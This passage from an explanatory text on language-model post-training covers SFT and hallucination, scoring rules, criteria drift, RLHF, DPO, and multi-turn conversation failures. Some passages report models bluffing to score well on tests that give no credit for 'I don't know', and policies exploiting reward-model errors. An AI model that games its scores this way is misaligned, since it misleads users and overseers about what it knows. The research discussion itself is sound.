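The model learned the unknown facts slowly, so in mixed datasets they did almost no harm if training stopped early. With longer training, the harm grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. The model also got worse at types of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

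*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in three other models but explains it differently. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from 93% to 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

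To find the cause, they taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 percentage points with realistic names and 2.1 with codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes. If new facts simply taught a model to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

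Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece becomes more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too. Interference explains the loss of old facts better than a habit of guessing does, but it doesn't rule out guessing. The model might have learned to guess only about places whose names are codes, and the experiment didn't measure how readily it answered questions about real places it knew nothing about.

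Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 with a form of self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. While teaching it the new facts, they penalised it for moving away from the copy's probabilities. It still learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Updating only the network's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Neither method used human feedback.

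### Labels made by testing the model first

Schulman's argument assumes that whoever writes the labels doesn't know what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues could tell, at least roughly, which facts the model knew because they had already asked it every question. In another experiment, half the training examples were facts the model didn't know, and the researchers replaced those answers with "I don't know".

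| Labels for unknown facts | Passes through the data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answers | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but also reduced right answers by four to seven points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the use. The new labels would suit a pharmacist, who needs to avoid wrong answers, better than a pub quiz team, which wants as many right answers as possible.

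So SFT can teach a model to admit ignorance, and Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning is too strong. They do need information about the particular model, which takes a lot of computation to collect. The study needed over 15 million answers to classify its dataset, and developers must repeat this work for each new model. But they don't need human feedback, because a program can compare the model's answers with recorded ones. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta used a related idea for its Llama 3 models, making sure that the fine-tuning examples matched what the models had learned in pretraining.

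This is harder for long answers. A biography may contain 50 facts, of which the model can state 35 correctly, so a single "I don't know" would be a poor label. The developer would have to test the model on each fact and then rewrite the biography to leave out or qualify the ones it gets wrong.

### How scoring affects guessing

Reinforcement learning doesn't discourage guessing if a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests encourage them to bluff.

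They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, $t$, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On average, a model with 95% confidence gains 0.5 points by answering, while one with 80% confidence loses 1 point and would score better by outputting "I don't know".

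Goldberg suggests a similar reward for training, but notes that a model may never say "I don't know", which leaves nothing to reward. He proposes teaching it the phrase with some supervised examples before reinforcement learning. Too large a penalty could also make the model refuse questions it can answer.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a pretrained model guesses, even if its training text contains no errors. If a person's birthday isn't in the text, the model minimizes its expected log loss by spreading its probability over all 365 dates. That spread correctly reflects its uncertainty, but if it has to produce one date, that date will almost certainly be wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

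Their general result links the share of false statements that a model generates to its error rate in telling true statements from false ones:

$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification errors} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The classification test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and counts a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The ratio of valid to false statements, $|V|/|E|$, is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and training with log loss tends to keep it small. If the model's error rate on the test is near one half, no better than chance, nearly all the statements it generates will be false.

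In a simplified model of such facts, the share of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit applies only to models that always try to match the distribution of their training text. A program that looked up answers in a database and returned "I don't know" when it found none would never hallucinate.

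### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Developers can test what a model knows before they write the labels, but finding out in advance what people want is harder. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a model's outputs. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was instructed to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, describe each in one sentence, and not extract hashtags.

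Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose their criteria and mark outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected checks that agreed with their marks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that most was enough. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Unlike in concept drift, the tweets and the facts stayed the same, and only people's standards changed.

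The rule about hashtags caused similar trouble. One participant thought the model shouldn't list Nike at all if the tweet only mentioned "#Nike", while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. Clearer instructions could have settled this, but participants noticed the ambiguity only when they saw the outputs.

Criteria drift makes early labels unreliable. Some participants went back to change their marks, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. A model trained on those marks would learn a standard that the participant no longer held.

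The study was small, and it can't show whether criteria would settle after several hours. Shankar and colleagues suspect they wouldn't, because people adapt their criteria to the faults they see, and a new model will have different faults. Participants might also have needed fewer changes if they had started with more careful rules.

A much larger study found that people's standards can rise over a longer period. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters could choose an answer, call a tie or say both were bad. The researchers included only models that had not changed, and followed the same pairs from May 2023 to August 2024.

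For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same voter, although the study identified voters by their network address, which several people can share. People became harder to satisfy, but their preferences between the two models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

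The votes don't include reasons, so they can't show whether people adopted new criteria or applied the old ones more strictly. The data also leave out the text of the prompts. The researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, length and difficulty, but some of the rise could still come from harder questions. Even so, a label of "acceptable" from 2023 may have meant something different by 2024.

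### Demonstrating and judging

A person can demonstrate the task by writing a summary for the dataset, or judge a model's summary by saying whether it is good. A judge can accept "The pool will shut in March" without having thought of that wording, and can notice a fault that nobody thought to mention in the instructions.

Judging also provides information that good examples alone can't. Suppose every summary in the dataset includes a date because every notice had one. A model could learn that summaries always need a date, and invent one for a notice without any. More examples of the same kind wouldn't correct this, but a judge who saw an invented date could reject it. Goldberg argues more generally that a learner limited to correct examples can be misled by what the teacher leaves out, while one that can try its own answers can find out which are wrong.

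Judging an output is often easier than writing one, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. But checking a person's birthday requires knowing the same fact as writing it down. Several participants in Shankar and colleagues' study also didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a short program can check more reliably.

Long technical work can be as hard to judge as to produce. Suppose an engineer reviews a 60-page calculation for a bridge in which every line is correct, but the author forgot the weight of snow. Nothing on the page shows the omission, so the reviewer may have to work out independently which loads the bridge must carry to find it. A reviewer who doesn't do this might approve a dangerously flawed calculation, and a model trained on that approval would learn from an incorrect label.

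Experts also struggle to judge technical work consistently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea in their own field twice, usually a few weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have had to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently distinguished from random variation.

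The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, so the study is better evidence that people rated inconsistently than that their standards changed together. The inconsistency still created a problem for training. The researchers used the first ratings to tune an AI system that selected ideas, and its second selection seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. Carrying out the projects would have tested the ideas better, but it would have taken far too much time and money.

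## Training on people's comparisons and what it adds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the model tries, and there may be hundreds of thousands, far more than people can judge. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences, and use its predictions as scores.

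### The steps of RLHF

Suppose the local newspaper from the previous section wants better summaries of council notices. It could proceed as follows:

1. Take a language model, usually after SFT, and let it write several summaries of each notice.
2. Ask editors to read the summaries in pairs and record which one they prefer. These records are the comparison data.
3. Train a reward model on the comparison data, so that it gives higher scores to the summaries editors preferred.
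4. Let the language model write new summaries and score them with the reward model. Training makes a summary more likely if it scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started.
5. Ask the editors to compare summaries from the improved model, add their answers to the comparison data, and repeat from step 3.

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model. They remove the last layer, which computes a probability for each possible next token, and replace it with one that computes a single number from the prompt and the finished output. Because the score applies to the whole summary, a reward model can score a summary that says "shut" as highly as one that says "close" and still give a low score to one with the wrong month.

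### From comparisons to scores

Editors record only which summary they prefer, so the reward model has to work out scores from their choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the score of output $a$, and $\sigma$ converts any difference in scores into a probability. If two summaries score 2 and 1, the model predicts that an editor will choose the first 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

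If $y_w$ is the output a person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the editor picked the higher-scoring summary and 1.31 if the editor picked the other. This is ordinary log loss, with the pair of summaries as the input and the editor's choice as the label.

Scores can also predict preferences between items nobody has compared. If editors choose $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 73% of the time, each pair's scores are one point apart, so $a$ should beat $c$ about 88% of the time. But no set of scores can represent a group that mostly prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$.

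### The penalty for moving away from the start

In the reinforcement learning step, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's outputs. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a strength $\beta$ that the developer chooses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write that this penalty stops the model from producing the same kind of output every time and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model learned from. A model that scores well on unfamiliar outputs may only be exploiting the reward model's errors.

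The best possible solution has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the newspaper's starting model writes only two summaries of the pool notice, one with the right month 20% of the time and one with the wrong month 80% of the time. The reward model scores the summary with the right month 2 and the other 1.

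| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Share of summaries with the right month after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

The same formula can also be solved for the score:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So any language model implies a set of scores, based on how much more likely each output is than under the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs in a comparison and cancels out. The loss for one comparison becomes

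$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new outputs during training, so in practice it resembles SFT on a dataset that also contains outputs to avoid. In the experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it performed at least as well as existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning.

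The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs have changed relative to each other. It would also be 0.22 if the preferred output became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The lost probability would then go to other outputs, which the comparison provides no direct information about.

### A backflip learned from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's comparisons could train the neural networks of the time. These networks controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these answers, while reinforcement learning used the reward model's scores to train these networks.

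Eight of the tasks were standard robot exercises with a known reward, such as moving forward quickly. The researchers hid this reward from the model and used it only to measure success. With 700 human comparisons per task, the model did nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert, the model never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. But in the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of model trained on the game's own score. A beginner rarely overtakes another car by chance and so earns few points, but the people comparing clips favoured any progress towards overtaking.

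The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person would find it hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and the researchers didn't know how to write a reward function for one. They compared clips themselves, and after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

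In a test where people gave all their feedback at the beginning, the reward model for Pong sometimes learned that losing points was bad but not that scoring them was good, and the player kept rallies going endlessly. The early clips didn't show the situations a better player would reach. DAgger addresses the same problem for demonstrations by having an expert label situations the model has reached.

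### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models related to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The models had to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They were first trained with SFT on summaries that the posters had written. The researchers then collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained the models further with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

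Judges preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Some of the difference came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which people tended to prefer. For the models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and SFT. After adjusting for length, judges still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the original authors' about 65% of the time.

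The reward models also detected differences that have little effect on the log loss. When the researchers changed a summary by swapping who did what, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The probability that an SFT model assigned to a summary was a poor guide to its quality. In pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained model, people preferred the more probable one at most half the time, while the reward model agreed with people 62% of the time.

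The test against SFT was unequal. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of work, while the SFT models had only the summaries that Reddit users had happened to write. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of time on writing good demonstrations, which they couldn't afford. The experiment shows that adding comparisons to the Reddit summaries helped a great deal, but not that an hour of comparing helps more than an hour of writing.

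The researchers also tried their models on news articles without further training. The larger feedback-trained model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on summaries from news websites. But those summaries were a weak standard. Judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to the website's summary, and many of the summaries left out a key point or mentioned something that wasn't in the article.

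The researchers also used the reward model without reinforcement learning. They had an SFT model write many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. When the two methods reached the same average score, people judged their summaries to be about equally good. Best-of-N requires no further training of the language model, but the model must write many summaries for every request.

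### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request a customer might make. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000. They ranked four to nine outputs at a time, because ranking nine produces 36 comparisons. The reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

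The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In a more informative comparison, they chose the largest InstructGPT model 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only had SFT on the demonstrations. Contractors who hadn't produced any training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than the tastes of its own trainers. As in the summary experiment, though, the extra stage required extra human work, and nobody tested how much the same amount of work on demonstrations would have improved the model.

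The SFT models' loss on demonstrations they hadn't trained on started rising after one pass through the data, but the researchers trained them for 16 passes because people liked the outputs better. So even among SFT models, a lower log loss didn't mean better answers.

Training on feedback also caused some forgetting. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in training on the original pretraining text greatly reduced these losses without making the contractors like the model less. InstructGPT still invented facts and accepted false premises in questions. When a task required it to use only the information in the prompt, it made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

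### Whether reinforcement learning adds any information

These results are puzzling. The developer fits the reward model to labelled comparisons with log loss, which is supervised learning. The reward model then scores the language model's new outputs without human involvement. If the comparisons already contain all the human information, training the language model directly on them should be enough.

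*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) connects this objection to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. The theorem implies that a reward model, like anything else computed from the comparisons, can lose some of the information the comparisons contain about people's preferences but can't add any.

The objection doesn't apply when people compare fresh outputs, as in the last step of RLHF, because those comparisons add new information. The endless rallies in Pong show that this information can matter. But reinforcement learning often improves a model within a single round, with no new comparisons, which is hard to explain if the objection is right.

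Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF is a form of imitation. In their view, fitting a reward model amounts to imitating the outputs people chose, and SFT on those outputs should lead to the same result. This would require unlimited computation and data that cover every case. In practice, the two methods fail in different ways. SFT penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything in the data, so a limited model spreads its probability widely. The reinforcement learning step penalises it for producing outputs that score badly, so it concentrates on a few good ones.

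Suppose a model of the household split between thermostat settings of 18 and 24 degrees can only represent its choice as a single bell curve. The best curve under log loss is wide and centred on 21, covering both groups, while the best curve under the other objective is narrow and centred around either 18 or 24, which at least satisfies half the household.

### Why both routes should lead to the same model

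Swamy and colleagues studied two ways to train a language model on the same comparisons. Offline training, such as ordinary DPO, fits the model to the comparisons directly. Online training first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model on its own outputs using the reward model's scores. The researchers proved that both methods produce the same language model under ideal conditions.

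The simplest version of the proof leaves out the starting model and replaces the penalty with a reward for varied outputs. Every language model $\pi$ implies a score for each output $y$, $r_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y)$, the sum of the log probabilities of the output's tokens. Suppose the possible reward models are exactly these scores.

Offline training picks the language model whose implied scores fit the comparisons best. Call it $\hat\pi$. Online training first picks the reward model that fits best, which must be $\log \hat\pi$, since the options are the same. It then looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises the average score plus the entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are:

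$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the largest possible value of the objective is zero, and only $\pi = \hat\pi$ reaches it. Training through a reward model therefore produces the same model that offline training had already found. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with a starting model, provided the network can represent the best solution.

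The proof assumes that training always finds the best solution and that the two kinds of model can represent the same scores. The second assumption is plausible, since developers usually build both from the same network.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two routes lead to the same model in practice, using the Reddit summaries again and the open Pythia models. They started the reward model and the offline model from the same SFT model and trained both on the same comparisons. For online training, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings as for offline training, so only the training data differed.

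Online training still produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, which preferred them to the alternatives more often than it did summaries from offline training. The lead was 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of various sizes. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline training, without any new human data. The theory therefore leaves out something important, and the researchers tested several explanations.

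| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training simply takes more steps | A second pass of offline training | A round of online training helped more |
| Online training keeps the model closer to its start | The same penalty for both methods | Online training still won |
| Extra outputs make a good solution easier to find | Nearly three times as many outputs for online training | Almost no further improvement |
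| Reward models make better use of varied data | Comparisons between outputs of a single model | Online training still improved the offline model |

The last test is less clear than the others. Online training only matched offline training when it started from the SFT model on this narrower dataset. Swamy and colleagues say they expected this, since the reward model was relabelling the kind of output that GPT-4o had already labelled. Online training did better only when it started from the offline model. They don't rule out that these factors contribute, but argue that none of them explains the whole gap.

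Another possibility is that outputs from the current model are valuable in themselves, as in DAgger. But in DAgger an expert labels the new situations, whereas here a reward model trained on the old comparisons labeled them.

Reward models might also handle unfamiliar outputs better. In best-of-N tests, selecting summaries with reward models gave better results than selecting them with the scores implied by DPO. But reward models also predicted people's choices better on familiar data, even though both kinds of model started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons. A full explanation has to account for that advantage on familiar data too.

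### Judging as the easier thing to learn

The remaining explanation is the generation–verification gap, which the previous section discussed in people. Swamy and colleagues apply it to what networks have to learn.

Learning to judge routes through a maze tends to take less data than learning to produce them, even though the two networks may be equally large. A reward model only has to learn that good routes reach the exit and don't pass through walls, while a model that produces routes has to learn which way to turn at every junction. The rule for judging is simpler, and networks tend to learn simple rules from less data.

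On this account, the reward model first learns a fairly simple rule for what makes a good summary. The reinforcement learning step then searches only among language models that do well under some simple rule. Offline training searches among all language models, including many that fit the comparisons but don't follow any simple rule, and it needs more data to exclude them. Online training would therefore help by narrowing the search, even though it adds no information.

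If this is right, a small reward model should be enough. In best-of-N tests, reward models much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as reward models of its size, and much larger ones did no better.

If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging an output is no simpler than producing one. In one of two tests of this, Swamy and colleagues asked for summaries of only two words. Producing a summary that short is hardly more complex than judging one, because it involves so few decisions. Online training improved the offline model's win rate by only about one percentage point. But two-word summaries may leave any method little room for improvement, so this result alone is weak evidence.

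In the other experiment, the researchers made judging harder by replacing people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a model that knew that summary could copy it. Online training brought no improvement. An extra pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

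Together, the two tests make a good case that the gap matters for summaries. But all the experiments used one kind of task, and most relied on GPT-4o's judgments. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant over the range the researchers tried. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset was too small to show the effect. They expect online training to have a larger advantage on longer tasks that require planning, but they didn't test any.

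### Reward models built from demonstrations

If part of the benefit comes from learning to judge, some of it should be achievable without any comparisons. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a reward model using only demonstrations. They alternated between two steps. One adjusted the reward model to score the demonstrations higher than the language model's own outputs. The other trained the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting models did better than models trained with SFT on the same demonstrations, both at summarizing Reddit posts and in general conversation.

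*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) computed rewards without training a separate reward model. It used two copies of a language model, one saved halfway through SFT and one at the end. Each token's reward was its log probability under the final copy minus its log probability under the halfway copy, so tokens that had become more likely during the second half of training received higher rewards. In one example problem, a worker earned $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens stayed the same. Reinforcement learning with these rewards improved on SFT for four models on four instruction-following tests.

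So some of the improvement over SFT comes from scoring a model's own outputs and doesn't depend on people's comparisons. Neither study measured how much comparisons would have added. A demonstration doesn't show which of two flawed answers people would prefer, and the reward model in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* can learn preferences only if the demonstrations reflect them.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

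*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning by training models on an arithmetic game and on navigation from street images, then changing the rules or the appearance of the task. Suppose a model has learned a card game in which a king counts as 10, and a new rule makes it 13. A model that has memorised the old solutions will fail, while one that has learned to apply the stated rule can adapt. Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with both kinds of change, but those trained with SFT mostly didn't. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at recognising what was in the images.

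The rewards in this study depended on whether the final answer was right, which a program can check, so the result is not evidence for human feedback in particular. SFT was still necessary because reinforcement learning needed answers in a stable format, which the models didn't produce before SFT.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, object to the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT loss makes the recorded outputs more likely, whether they came from human writers, a stronger model, or the saved successes of a long search. SFT can teach a behaviour that the demonstrations cover well, but the loss doesn't help find one they don't contain. So the comparison means little unless it also specifies where the demonstrations came from.

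This is an argument, not an experiment, but several results support it. The controlled comparison by Swamy and colleagues used the same loss for both methods and varied only where the training data came from. In the earlier experiments on forgetting, SFT preserved old skills about as well as reinforcement learning when the dataset consisted of the model's own correct answers. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, also looks for the cause in the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It notes that small models trained with SFT on a stronger model's answers can outperform models trained with reinforcement learning at reasoning, although they may still do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

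Li and Liu examine reinforcement learning in the same way. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, it mainly makes some existing behaviours more common and others rarer. Rare behaviours are hard to promote. Under the formula for the best solution, if one answer starts out a million times less likely than another, its score must be higher by $\beta \ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about $13.8\,\beta$, for the two to become equally likely. The model would also have to produce the answer during training first, which might take a million attempts. A few demonstrations, or a search that uses tools, could make such an answer common enough for rewards to reinforce.

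## Refining outputs through continuing feedback

If a chatbot suggests beef stew and the user replies "I don't eat meat", the model can use that remark in its next reply because it is now part of the conversation. The model's weights stay the same, so the next vegetarian who asks for a recipe may get beef stew too. But the company that runs the chatbot can also save the exchange and train on it, which changes the weights and therefore the replies everyone gets later. Refinement within a conversation depends on how well the model uses new input, while learning across conversations depends on whether developers can turn users' reactions into a good training signal.

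### Requests spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use information that arrives bit by bit. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds at most one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could respond if the model asked for a particular fact.

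The table shows average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the 15 models tested.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
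| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. The rewording didn't cause the drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message. The models even had an advantage in the longer conversations, because each conversation ended as soon as any attempt was right.

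Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but their success depended on how the conversation happened to go. Even when the models chose the most likely token every time, which removes most of the randomness, GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points.

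The researchers found four behaviors that contributed. Models proposed full solutions too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then built on their own wrong attempts, so their answers became longer and more cluttered. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the middle ones. Their long replies also left more room for assumptions, which they later treated as the user's requirements. This resembles compounding error in agents.

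Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop for GPT-5.2, whose average on four tasks fell from 91% to 48.5% even though they revealed the pieces in a logical order.

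### Why models don't recover

A user could try repeating the whole request at the end of the conversation. When Laban and colleagues added such a message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. But the average was 90.9% when the same list of requirements was given at the start of a new conversation, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score.

In Liu and colleagues' method, a second model, the mediator, reads the earlier conversation and writes one complete request, which is all the assistant sees. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few examples, each pairing a failed conversation with the full instructions. One rule was to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

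Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what a particular user means and what a model expects an average user to mean. They argue that better models can't close this gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true of the early messages, but by the last one the user has supplied every fact, which is the only reason the mediator can succeed. A tool that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%. The models' main difficulty therefore seems to be combining the facts into one request rather than remembering them.

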